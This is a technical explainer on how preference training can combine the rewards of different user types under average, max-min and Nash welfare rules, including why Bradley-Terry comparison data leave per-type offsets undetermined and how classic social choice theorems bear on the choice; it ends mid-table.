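# Average, max-min and Nash welfare: choosing how one AI model weighs the rewards of different users

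## One model, several kinds of user, and three ways to combine their rewards

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which is better, and trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers rely on these comparisons because nobody can fully describe a good answer, but people recognise one fairly reliably. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

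Standard RLHF treats the people who give the judgements as interchangeable, though they often want different things. Some prefer long answers and others short ones, and they may disagree about politics, tone or risk. If a single model has to serve them all, its developer needs a rule for weighing one group's gains against another's losses. Three candidates are to maximise the average of the groups' rewards, the reward of the worst-off group (max-min), or the product of the rewards (Nash welfare).

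### From comparisons to a trained model

A prompt x is what the user types, and a response y is what the model returns. A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so π(y | x) is the probability of y given x. A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how much a person or group values y as a response to x.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good examples of the task to get the reference policy π_ref. Labellers then compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with high scores.

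Nobody observes the rewards themselves, only the choices. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

Pr(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response is equally likely to be chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

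The reinforcement learning step does not maximise reward alone. For each prompt the developer maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ; π_ref)

where E is the expectation over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. The strength β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

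π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ; π_opt). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. With a small β, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, provided the reference policy gives it some chance. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

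One can also invert the solution to find the reward differences for which a given policy would be optimal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, uses this to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### User types, and why one policy for all of them

So far, this report has used one reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses one for each user type. A user type u is a group of people who share a reward function r(x, y; u). Choices within each type follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the choices of the whole population follow a mixture of these models. The paper uses types because learning a separate reward function for every individual is impractical with finite data.

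Dividing users into separate types is a simplification, since real groups overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead studies overlapping groups and requires a single policy to give each group welfare comparable to the best that group could have had.

Another option is to give each type of user its own model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) develops this approach, including a version with a model for each person. Because fine-tuning a model per individual may be impractical, the paper also proposes grouping similar users into clusters and training one model per cluster. Using more clusters allows a closer fit to each user but increases the statistical error of the estimates. Unless the members of a cluster agree completely, someone still has to decide how to combine their rewards.

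Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a universal policy, a single policy for users of every type. First, the developer may be unable to tell a person's type when they use the model. Annotators can fill out a questionnaire, but a user's question may reveal nothing about their type. Second, a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. A developer may not want the answer to a question about drug doses to vary with the reader's preferences.

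The stronger reason for a single policy here seems to be that the model can't see which kind of user it is serving, although this reason weakens when a product keeps a history of each user. The other reason, that some questions have a correct answer, also supports a single policy but is hard to reconcile with combining rewards at all. If there is a correct dose, the developer should not be averaging anyone's preferences about it.

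A developer who never chooses a rule for combining preferences still ends up using one. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting one reward model to their pooled choices already aggregates their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same criticism of labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors. It lists max-min training among the methods that make the rule more explicit, but notes that parts of this literature are still preprints and not settled practice.

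### Average, minimum and product

Write V_u(π) for the expected reward of type u under the policy π, taken over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. Write w_u for the type's share of the population. The three aggregation rules are then:

- Expected reward, or simply the average: maximise Σ_u w_u · V_u(π).
- Max-min: maximise min_u V_u(π).
- Nash welfare: maximise Π_u V_u(π), the product over all types.

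In training, the developer normally subtracts the KL penalty from whichever of these is in use.

Suppose there are two equally large types, A and B, and three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Reward to A | Reward to B | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 |
| y2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Each rule leads to a different response. y1 has the highest average, because A's gain outweighs B's loss. y3 has the highest minimum, although moving there from y2 lowers A's reward by three points and raises B's by only one. y2 has the highest product, because a product responds to proportional changes, and going from y2 to y1 raises A's reward by 43% but cuts B's by two thirds.

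The product makes sense only for positive rewards, since two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, secure this by adding a fixed constant to every reward. They also show that the three rules belong to one family. For M equally weighted parties with positive values v_1 to v_M, the family is

W_α(v) = ((v_1^α + … + v_M^α) / M)^(1/α), for α ≤ 1 and α ≠ 0

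Setting α = 1 gives the average. At α = 0 the definition uses the geometric mean, which ranks policies exactly as the product does, and as α falls towards minus infinity the formula approaches the minimum. Lowering α thus gives more weight to low rewards. In the table, y1 wins for α above roughly 0.73, y2 between there and about −1.63, and y3 below that. The compromise response, y2, therefore wins under a fairly wide range of rules, including Nash welfare.

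To justify the average, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person ranks gambles in the way expected utility theory requires, and society's ranking meets the same requirements and treats people symmetrically. If society is also indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then it must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Chakraborty and colleagues take max-min from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, for which they cite Amartya Sen. Under that rule, society should make the lowest individual utility as high as possible. Zhong and colleagues defend Nash welfare more pragmatically, as a balance between total utility and its distribution.

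All of these comparisons assume that the numbers for A and B can be meaningfully compared. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data cannot provide such numbers, and that only weighted sums of rewards are well defined on that data.

### One response at a time, or the policy as a whole

The definitions above apply each rule to the types' expected rewards under the whole policy. A developer could also apply the rule to the rewards of every single response, and then take the expectation. For max-min, the choice is between

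min_u E[r(x, y; u)] and E[min_u r(x, y; u)]

Researchers who study reinforcement learning with several objectives use the term "scalarised expected returns" for averaging before combining the rewards, and "expected scalarised returns" for averaging afterwards (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026, *It's a matter of timescale*). The two orders agree for a weighted sum, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. They can lead to different policies for a minimum or a product.

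Zhong and colleagues give an example in which two equally large parties face three options, worth (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) to them. The average reward is ½ for every option, but max-min and Nash welfare are both highest for the compromise, (½, ½). A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two extremes also gives each party an expected reward of ½. If a developer averages each party's reward over responses before applying max-min or Nash welfare, the coin toss scores the same as the compromise. If the developer applies the welfare function to each response and then averages, the coin toss scores zero, because every toss leaves one party with nothing. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 to each party, the coin toss would score higher than the compromise under the first method and still score zero under the second.

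The coin toss also shows where max-min conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. If the developer averages first, each extreme scores 0 but a lottery between them scores ½, and under expected utility theory a lottery cannot be better than all of its prizes. If the developer averages last, society's ranking obeys expected utility theory, but it puts the sure compromise above the coin toss even though both parties are indifferent between them, which breaks the theorem's last condition. Someone who favours max-min therefore has to give up one of these two premises, depending on when the developer averages.

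Which order suits a language model depends on how people use it. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about average performance, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Someone who asks a model hundreds of everyday questions is more like the company, since good and bad answers even out, while someone with a single question about a diagnosis is more like the patient. Averaging first also lets gains on some prompts offset losses on others, so a type of user who gets poor answers to medical questions can count as well served because they get good answers about cooking.

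Chakraborty et al. and Zhong et al. both define max-min on expected rewards under the policy. Shirali et al. have a result against max-min, but they state it for the rewards of single responses.

In the example with y1, y2 and y3, the order happens not to change the winners, as long as there is no KL penalty. If the developer averages last, no mixture of responses can beat the best single response, because a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores. A mixture could in principle do better when the developer averages first, so each rule needs to be checked.

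Mixing responses cannot raise the average, since the average reward of a mixture never exceeds that of its best member. It doesn't help with max-min either. B never gets more than A from any of the three responses, so the minimum is always B's expected reward, which is highest when the model always gives y3. Nor can mixing raise Nash welfare above what y2 gives. The quantity V_A/7 + V_B/3 equals 1.76 for y1, 2 for y2 and 1.90 for y3, so no mixture can push it above 2. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so V_A · V_B is at most 21. The model reaches 21 by always giving y2, while an even mixture of y1 and y3 gives expected rewards of 7 and 2.5, and a product of 17.5.

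With a KL penalty, the best policy is a mixture of responses. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of 1/3 and the developer maximises the average reward with β = 1, the exact solution gives y1 a probability of 55%, y2 33% and y3 12%. At β = 0.1, y1 gets more than 99%.

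## Why comparison data rule out max-min and Nash welfare on raw rewards

Suppose a developer knows every annotator's type and has fitted a separate reward function to each type. Before combining these functions, the developer has to know how much of each one the comparisons really determine. If the rewards r(x, y; u) account for the choices of type u, then so do the rewards r(x, y; u) + c(u), where c(u) is any constant. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this offset cancels:

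σ([r(x, y2; u) + c(u)] − [r(x, y1; u) + c(u)]) = σ(r(x, y2; u) − r(x, y1; u))

Adding an offset to each type's rewards leaves every comparison probability unchanged for that type, and therefore for the population as a whole. Even infinitely many comparisons would fit every offset equally well. The offset can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

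Two reward models that differ only by an offset fit the comparisons equally well, so the overall level of a trained model's scores comes from incidental features of training, such as the model's initial parameter values.

### How offsets change the winner

In the earlier example, the rewards to types A and B were (10, 1) for y1, (7, 3) for y2 and (4, 4) for y3, and each rule had a different winner. The developer could equally well have ended up with rewards that are 10 points higher for B, or 10 points higher for A:

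| Offset | Rule | y1 | y2 | y3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B + 10 | Average | 10.5 | 10 | 9 | y1 |
| B + 10 | Minimum | 10 | 7 | 4 | y1 |
| B + 10 | Product | 110 | 91 | 56 | y1 |
| A + 10 | Average | 10.5 | 10 | 9 | y1 |
| A + 10 | Minimum | 1 | 3 | 4 | y3 |
| A + 10 | Product | 20 | 51 | 56 | y3 |

Everyone's choices are the same in both versions. B values y3 three points above y1, and so chooses it 95% of the time, whether B's rewards run from 1 to 4 or from 11 to 14. But in the second case B's rewards are so high that A has the lowest reward whatever the response, so max-min selects A's favourite. Offsets don't change which response has the highest average, because they add the same amount, Σ_u w_u · c(u), to the average of every response (5 in this example).

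Smaller offsets can also change the max-min choice. Let d be the offset for B minus the offset for A. Max-min picks y3 if d is below 1, y2 if d is between 1 and 6, and y1 if d is above 6. The comparisons don't determine d, so they can't determine which response max-min picks.

Adding the same constant to everybody's rewards never changes the max-min choice, but it can change the Nash choice. If both types gain k points, the product is (10 + k)(1 + k) for y1 and (7 + k)(3 + k) for y2, so y1 overtakes y2 once k exceeds 11. The size of the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to keep all rewards positive therefore affects how much Nash welfare protects low rewards. For a reward v and very large k, log(k + v) is close to log k + v/k, so maximising the product becomes almost the same as maximising the average.

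Applying max-min and Nash welfare to each type's expected reward under the whole policy, V_u(π), doesn't remove the problem, because an offset raises V_u(π) by the same amount for every policy. In both versions in the table, always giving the winning response beats every mixture of responses, so the winners are those in the table. With an offset of 2 for B, the best max-min policy is an even mixture of y2 and y3, which gives each type an expected reward of 5.5.

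If the developer averages rewards over responses and prompts before applying the rule, only the average of each type's offsets over all prompts matters, so there is only one unknown per type. If the developer instead applies max-min to each response separately, there is one unknown per type for every prompt, and the model could favour A on one prompt and B on the next without anyone's choices supporting the switch.

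### Proposition 3.1 and its proof

The example shows that two particular rules fail. Shirali and colleagues make a more general claim in their Proposition 3.1. They consider any rule f that takes the rewards of all types for a single response and returns one number. Suppose f puts the responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Then, under mild regularity conditions, they claim that f must be affine:

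f(r) = Σ_u a_u · r_u + b

Here r is the list of rewards that the types assign to one response, and the weights a_u and the constant b are fixed numbers. Neither a minimum nor a product has this form. The proposition already appears in a February 2025 draft. In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year, Shirali and colleagues still presented the average reward as the best target for a single policy.

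The proof goes as follows.

1. **Offset invariance.** If the rewards r fit the comparisons, so do the rewards r + c, where c is a list containing one offset for each type. The rule must therefore put the responses in the same order for every c.

2. **A functional equation.** From this, Shirali and colleagues infer that there is a function ψ such that, for all reward lists r1 and r2 and all offsets c,

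 f(r2 + c) − f(r1 + c) = ψ(r2 − r1)

 In words, the difference in score between two responses depends only on how much their rewards differ.

3. **Removing ψ.** Setting c = −r1 gives f(r2 − r1) − f(0) = ψ(r2 − r1). So ψ(r) = f(r) − f(0) for every r.

4. **Cauchy's equation.** Setting c = 0, r1 = r and r2 = r + Δ gives f(r + Δ) − f(r) = ψ(Δ). The left side also equals ψ(r + Δ) − ψ(r), and therefore

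 ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ)

5. **Linearity.** Cauchy's equation implies that doubling r doubles ψ(r), that halving r halves it, and so on for every rational multiple. If f is continuous or monotone, the same holds for all real multiples. ψ(r) is then a weighted sum Σ_u a_u · r_u, and f is that sum plus the constant f(0).

Max-min violates the functional equation. With the original rewards, y1's minimum is 3 points below y3's. After the developer adds 10 to B's rewards, y1's minimum is 6 points above y3's, although the difference in reward between the two responses hasn't changed for either type.

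The regularity condition in the last step excludes only wildly discontinuous solutions to Cauchy's equation, which no developer would want. The proof also requires a large enough set of responses, so that rewards can take any value within an interval. This requirement is less innocent than it looks. Take the rule

f(r) = (r_A + r_B)/2 + 0.05 · sin(2π · r_B)

In the example, B's rewards are all whole numbers, so the sine term is the same for all three responses, whatever offset the developer adds to those rewards. The rule therefore passes the test without being affine, but it fails once B's rewards can also take values between whole numbers. Some non-affine rules can pass when there are few possible responses, but three responses were enough to rule out max-min and Nash welfare.

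### Keeping the order and keeping the policy

The proof has a gap. Offset invariance, as the proposition states it, concerns the order of the responses, so it implies only that the sign of f(r2 + c) − f(r1 + c) doesn't depend on c. The functional equation also requires the size of this difference to stay the same, which offset invariance doesn't imply.

The exponential of the average is a counterexample. Adding offsets multiplies every response's score by the same positive factor, which changes the gaps between the scores but not their order. The rule therefore meets the proposition's condition but isn't affine.

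For a continuous rule, keeping the order implies something slightly weaker:

f(r) = g(Σ_u a_u · r_u), where g is a strictly increasing function

The argument uses neutral changes, meaning changes in rewards that leave society's evaluation the same. Because offsets don't affect the order, whether a change is neutral doesn't depend on the starting rewards. The sum of two neutral changes is therefore neutral. Half of a neutral change is also neutral, because if it were an improvement, applying it twice would be an improvement too, and the full change would not be neutral. Together with continuity, these facts imply that every multiple of a neutral change is neutral.

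With two types, the neutral changes must therefore form a straight line through the origin, unless the rule is indifferent between all outcomes. They can't consist of the origin alone, because one could then gradually rotate an improvement into its exact opposite, a worsening, without passing through a neutral change, which would contradict continuity. The same argument gives a plane for three types, and so on.

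We can plot A's reward against B's and draw curves through outcomes that a rule treats as equally good. For a weighted sum, these are parallel straight lines. For max-min they are L-shaped, with the corner where the two rewards are equal, and for Nash welfare they are hyperbolas. An offset moves all the responses across the plot together but leaves the curves where they are. The order of the responses is certain to stay the same only if the curves are parallel straight lines. Taking the exponential of the weighted sum changes the number attached to each line but not the order of the responses.

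The gap closes if one asks for the same policy instead of the same order. When f(r(y)) takes the place of the reward in the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, the policy stays the same after an offset only if every response's score changes by the same amount. So for any two responses,

f(r2 + c) − f(r1 + c) = f(r2) − f(r1)

Under this condition, offsets don't change the size of the difference, as the functional equation requires. Setting c = −r1 shows that the difference depends only on r2 − r1, and the rest of the proof follows. In the text before the proposition, Shirali and colleagues call a problem well-defined if it has the same optimal policy for every reward consistent with the data. Their result seems right under that definition but slightly too strong as worded in the proposition.

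The difference between the two conditions can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives y1, y2 and y3 equal probability, and the developer uses the exponential of the average with β = 100. The trained policy then chooses y1 with probability 65%. Adding 2 points to all of B's rewards raises this to 93%, although the ranking of the responses stays the same. With the plain average, no offset changes the policy. A developer who wants only the top response and uses no KL penalty can ignore this difference, since any increasing function of the average has the same winner.

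None of this rescues max-min or Nash welfare. They fail even the weaker condition, because an offset can change their order.

The proposition doesn't exclude rules that use more than one response's rewards at a time. Shirali and colleagues mention one in a footnote, the Borda count, which scores a response by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Offsets don't change the Borda ranking because they don't change comparison probabilities. They also don't affect the method that Zhong and colleagues use when a party's preferences may not fit any numerical reward, because it works directly from each party's pairwise choice probabilities. Rules that subtract a baseline from each type's reward also use a second outcome, so the proposition excludes max-min and Nash welfare only on raw rewards.

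### Affine does not yet mean equal weights

An affine rule can have any weights, including zero or negative ones. A developer can therefore pass the test by counting only A's rewards, by maximising A's reward minus B's, or by ignoring the users and giving every response the same score.

Offset invariance rules out some ways of combining rewards, but doesn't by itself rule out any of the three responses. If A's reward has positive weight a and B's has positive weight 1 − a, the scores are 1 + 9a for y1, 3 + 4a for y2 and 4 for y3. y3 scores highest if a is below 0.25, y2 if a is between 0.25 and 0.4, and y1 if a is above 0.4.

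Getting from here to the average takes further assumptions unrelated to the data. Under the Pareto principle, society is better off if everyone gains, which rules out negative weights and a rule that ignores everybody. Under the strong form, society is also better off if one person gains and nobody loses, which makes every weight positive. Under anonymity, swapping two people's positions should make no difference, which makes the weights equal. Shirali and colleagues rely on something like anonymity when they call the average the natural choice, arguing that other weights would treat people unequally and need a strong justification.

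The winner can depend on whether anonymity applies to people or to types. A type's weight is its share of the population if anonymity applies to people, while all types have the same weight, regardless of size, if it applies to types. Suppose that only 30% of users are of type A. Equal weight per person then makes y2 the winner, with a score of 4.2 against 4 for y3 and 3.7 for y1, while equal weight per type still makes y1 the winner. Equal weight per person seems easier to defend, because the developer defined the types for convenience, and under equal weight per type, splitting one type into two identical halves would double its influence.

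### The older theorem about sums

Economists studied the same question in the 1970s, asking how society should rank outcomes given a utility function for each person. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper about systems that serve many agents, summarizes their findings: the form of the social ranking depends on the ethical axioms and on what one can compare between people.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who must rank at least three outcomes for every possible set of individual utility functions. They express what the planner can compare as an invariance axiom, which lists the changes to the utility numbers that must leave the ranking alone. If the planner can't compare people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. The only ranking that satisfies their independence axiom and the strong Pareto principle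 is then a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide.

Their theorem on utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise the sum of utilities, uses four axioms:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities from those two outcomes.
- *Strong Pareto*: society is indifferent if everyone's utility is the same in both outcomes, and prefers an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody.
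- *Anonymity*: permuting the utility functions among people doesn't change the ranking.
- *Invariance to individual origins*: the ranking stays the same if the planner multiplies everyone's utilities by one common positive number and adds a separate constant for each person.

The invariance axiom lets the planner compare gains between people but not levels of utility. The planner can know that A gains more than B loses, but not whether A is better off than B. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the sum of utilities is the only ranking that satisfies all four axioms.

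Their proof is short, and the example illustrates it if A and B now stand for two individual people. Independence and strong Pareto together imply that only the utility numbers matter, not which outcome they belong to. Compare y1, worth (10, 1), with a hypothetical outcome worth (7, 4), which has the same sum. By anonymity, the planner can put each pair in ascending order, as (1, 10) and (4, 7). By invariance, the planner can then subtract the smaller of the two numbers in each position from both, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 3) twice, so the two outcomes are equally good. For larger groups, the proof repeats these steps as often as necessary.

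The hypothetical outcome (7, 4) also shows why an outcome with a larger sum must rank higher. It is better for B than y2, which is worth (7, 3), and no worse for A, so it is better for society by the strong Pareto principle. Since y1 is as good for society as (7, 4), y1 is also better than y2.

The proof uses only separate offsets for each person, not changes of scale, and those offsets are exactly what comparison data leave undetermined. It relies on anonymity and the Pareto principle instead of the continuity assumption from Proposition 3.1. D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem concerns the ranking of outcomes rather than the exact function that produces it, so it doesn't have the gap that the exponential exposes.

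The theorem is a weaker defence of the average than it may seem. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that utilitarianism ignores how utility is distributed, and say that this follows directly from the invariance axiom. A planner who can't tell who is worse off can't give priority to the worse off, so the theorem can't show that doing so would be wrong.

### If levels are comparable instead

d'Aspremont and Gevers have a parallel result for a planner who can compare levels but not gains. Its invariance axiom says that the ranking must stay the same if the planner applies the same increasing function to everyone's utilities. Such a function preserves who is better off than whom, but it can stretch or shrink gains at will.

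A transformation of this kind never changes which response max-min selects, but it can change which response has the highest average. In the example, if we take the square root of every reward, y3 still has the highest minimum. But the averages become about 2.08 for y1, 2.19 for y2 and 2 for y3, so y2 replaces y1 as the response with the highest average.

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, a refinement of max-min. It compares the worst-off people in two outcomes and, if they are equally well off, moves on to the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin ranks (4, 5) above (4, 4), as the strong Pareto principle requires, whereas max-min treats them as equally good.

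The result still assumes independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, plus two more axioms. Separability requires that people who are indifferent between all the outcomes not affect the ranking. Minimal equity excludes only the mirror image of leximin, which puts the best-off person first.

The central step concerns a conflict between two people when one of them is worse off in both outcomes. For example, moving from y1 to y2 raises B's reward from 1 to 3 and lowers A's from 10 to 7, so B prefers y2 and A prefers y1, but B is worse off than A in both. An increasing function can turn 1, 3, 7 and 10 into any other four numbers in ascending order, such as 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, so the size of each person's gain can't matter. Either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind or the better-off person does, and the equity condition excludes the second possibility. d'Aspremont and Gevers recognise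 how extreme this is, since the worst-off person wins even when everyone else is on the other side.

Comparison data don't fit this version of the theorem. Taking the square root of B's rewards would reduce the probability that B chooses y3 over y1 from 95% to 73%, so annotators' choices carry information about gains, which the leximin axiom treats as meaningless. But no annotator compares A's position under one response with B's position under another, which leximin requires. d'Aspremont and Gevers find that utilitarianism and leximin are both compatible with all the other axioms, so the choice between them depends entirely on what the planner can compare.

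### If both are comparable

Perhaps a developer could collect other data that also reveal levels. It would then be natural to drop the separate offsets and allow only multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought this was the natural assumption once any comparison between people is possible, and left open which rules would satisfy it.

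Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978) shows that the sum of utilities can still be derived. He keeps independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and adds continuity, which requires outcomes that are almost equally good for everyone to rank almost equally. Independence, strong Pareto and continuity imply that the planner maximises some continuous function of people's utilities. Separability makes this function a sum, Σ_i g_i(u_i), and anonymity makes every g_i the same function g. The proof must then show that g is a straight line.

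For this, Maskin looks for the utility level t at which two people are together as well off as if one had 1 and the other 0. Because the ranking survives a common change of scale and origin, the same fraction t must work for any two levels a and b:

2 · g(b + t(a − b)) = g(a) + g(b), for a > b

Applying this equation to several pairs of levels gives 3t − 2t² = 1. Since t is below 1, t = ½. The value of g halfway between any two levels is therefore the average of its values at those levels, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line.

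Max-min and Nash welfare now fail for different reasons. Max-min ranks responses the same way after a common change of scale and origin, so the data would no longer rule it out. But it violates the strong Pareto principle and separability. If one user's reward is very low and the same for every response, max-min ranks all the responses equally, even if other users prefer some of them. Leximin avoids both problems but isn't continuous, since a tiny loss to the worst-off person can outweigh a huge gain to someone else. Choosing leximin over the sum therefore means giving up continuity, which is an ethical choice that doesn't depend on missing information.

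Nash welfare satisfies separability but fails the invariance condition, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility can change its ranking. Maskin notes that this condition may be too strong in one case, citing Sen's suggestion that there may be a special level of utility below which misery dominates. If such a level exists, moving everyone's utilities up or down relative to it matters, and rules that depend on absolute levels become possible again.

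### What the 2025 result adds

Maskin sought a different theorem because he found the informational assumption of d'Aspremont and Gevers "somewhat arbitrary". It is indeed hard to imagine a planner who can measure exactly how much each person gains but has no idea who is better off. Preference training is a realistic case because, under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' choices determine differences in reward but not each type's offset. Shirali and colleagues can therefore derive from a statistical model what the older theorem has to assume. However, the derivation depends on that model, which also puts every type's rewards on the same scale by assuming that a given difference in reward makes everyone's choices equally consistent. That assumption may well be false.

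The other addition is the link to training. The older theorems are about ranking outcomes, and the average and its exponential give the same ranking. A KL-regularised policy also depends on the gaps between scores, so a developer needs the stronger, affine form. But Proposition 3.1 constrains the weights less, since it has no counterpart to the Pareto principle or anonymity.

A developer who still wants max-min or Nash welfare has to fix the offsets in some other way. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a preparatory stage in which an observer chooses which utility numbers to treat as comparable, and warn that others may not agree with the choice. For a language model, this means deciding what counts as an equally good position for two types of user, for example by giving both the same score under the reference policy. Comparisons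 can't show that this decision is correct, but the developer can state it openly instead of using whatever offsets training happens to produce.

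## Rules that count each user's gain from a baseline

One way to fix the offsets is to pick an outcome as the baseline and count only what each type gains from it. If the baseline is a response y0, type u's gain from y is r(x, y; u) − r(x, y0; u), and the offset cancels:

[r(x, y; u) + c(u)] − [r(x, y0; u) + c(u)] = r(x, y; u) − r(x, y0; u)

Offsets also leave the gains unchanged when they vary from prompt to prompt, or when the baseline is a whole policy, as long as the developer averages the rewards of the policy and the baseline over the same prompts. The comparisons therefore determine each type's gain, and so also the smallest gain and the product of the gains. Since offsets don't change the gains, they don't change which policy maximises either quantity under a KL penalty.

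Proposition 3.1 doesn't cover such rules, because a gain involves two outcomes. The smallest gain over y0 isn't affine, but it gives every response a single score, which the comparisons determine. Shirali and colleagues' broader summary of their result, that only an affine aggregation of the types' reward functions gives a well-defined alignment problem, is therefore too strong if read literally.

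Suppose the example has a fourth response y0, such as an empty reply, worth 3 to A and 0 to B. Measured from y0, the gains are (7, 1) for y1, (4, 3) for y2 and (1, 4) for y3. The max-min choice changes from y3 on raw rewards to y2 on gains, because y2 has the largest minimum gain. It also has the largest product of gains, 12 against 7 for y1 and 4 for y3.

The baseline has to move with the rewards. If B's rewards come out 10 points higher after another training run, B's baseline must rise from 0 to 10. If a developer keeps subtracting the original baselines of 3 and 0, the rule again uses only one response's rewards and fails for the same reason as raw max-min.

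A minimum standard for one group has the same problem. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a developer who maximises a main population's reward, less a KL penalty, while keeping a protected group's expected reward at or above a fixed threshold. They point out that such a threshold needs a zero point for rewards, because adding a prompt-dependent offset to the group's rewards changes its welfare level but none of its choices between responses. If B is the protected group, the threshold is 3 and there is no KL penalty, the model always gives y2. If 10 points are added to B's rewards, even y1 gives B 11, so the threshold no longer constrains the model and it gives y1.

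Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a gain over the reference policy avoids this, but is a different constraint. A group that the reference policy serves badly can gain the required amount and still be badly off.

### The origin in Nash welfare

The standard source for Nash welfare already has a baseline. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that there is a special alternative, which they call the origin and which is one of the worst states for everyone in society. The Nash function multiplies people's gains over this origin:

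Π_i (u_i(y) − u_i(y0))

Nakamura and Kaneko set out several criteria that a reasonable social welfare function should satisfy, and prove that only the Nash function satisfies them all. The proposition therefore excludes the product of raw rewards, but not the rule they defend.

The product rule can be derived from the older theorem about sums. Expected utility theory fixes a person's utilities only up to an offset and a scale. Measuring gains from a baseline removes the offset but not the scale, so suppose that multiplying one person's gains by any positive number must not change the social ranking. Taking logarithms turns this change of scale into an offset, since log(λg) = log λ + log g. The proof of d'Aspremont and Gevers relies only on invariance to a separate offset for each person, so it also applies to the logarithms of positive gains. If the ranking of two outcomes depends only on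 the gains in those outcomes, and strong Pareto and anonymity hold, society must rank outcomes by the sum of the log gains, which gives the same ranking as the product of the gains.

The steps are the same as before, but with division instead of subtraction. y2's gains, (4, 3), have the same product as a hypothetical outcome's gains, (6, 2). In ascending order, the gains are (3, 4) and (2, 6). Dividing the two numbers in each position by the smaller one gives (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), which contain the same numbers in a different order.

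The rule doesn't require anyone to compare A's gains with B's, yet it avoids the dictatorship that Arrow's theorem would lead one to expect, because it uses the origin, y0. Arrow's independence axiom allows the ranking of y1 and y2 to depend only on people's attitudes to those two outcomes, whereas here it also depends on how both compare with y0. Using the rule therefore means accepting that y0, an outcome no user will ever get, can affect the choice.

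However, the product is less sensitive than the average to the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that scale reflects how consistently annotators choose. If B's annotators were more consistent and their reward differences were twice as large, the highest average would move from y1 to y2, but every product of gains would double, so their ranking would stay the same.

The assumption of a common worst state holds only roughly for language models. Of the three original responses, y3 is worst for type A and y1 is worst for type B, so the example needed y0. On a sensitive question, one type may consider a refusal the worst possible reply and another may consider it the best. How bad the origin is also affects the ranking. If it were worth less than −11 to both types, y1 would have a higher product than y2, so the developer has to decide whether the origin is an empty reply, gibberish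 or dangerous advice.

Gains from a distant baseline are also hard to measure. A's gain of 7 from y1 means that A prefers y1 to y0 in 99.91% of comparisons. A gain of 10 would raise this to 99.995%, and telling the two apart takes many thousands of comparisons. The developer can instead add up smaller gaps through intermediate responses, but only if annotators have compared those responses.

### Worst outcome, reference policy and best outcome

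The reference policy and each type's own best outcome are also natural baselines in preference training. A type's gain from its best outcome is zero or negative, and the size of the shortfall is its regret. Maximising the smallest of these gains is therefore the same as minimising the largest regret.

In the example, the reference policy gives y1, y2 and y3 equal probability. The table leaves out the KL penalty and shows max-min applied to each type's expected gain.

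| Baseline | Its value to A and B | Best single response | Best policy | Expected rewards of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
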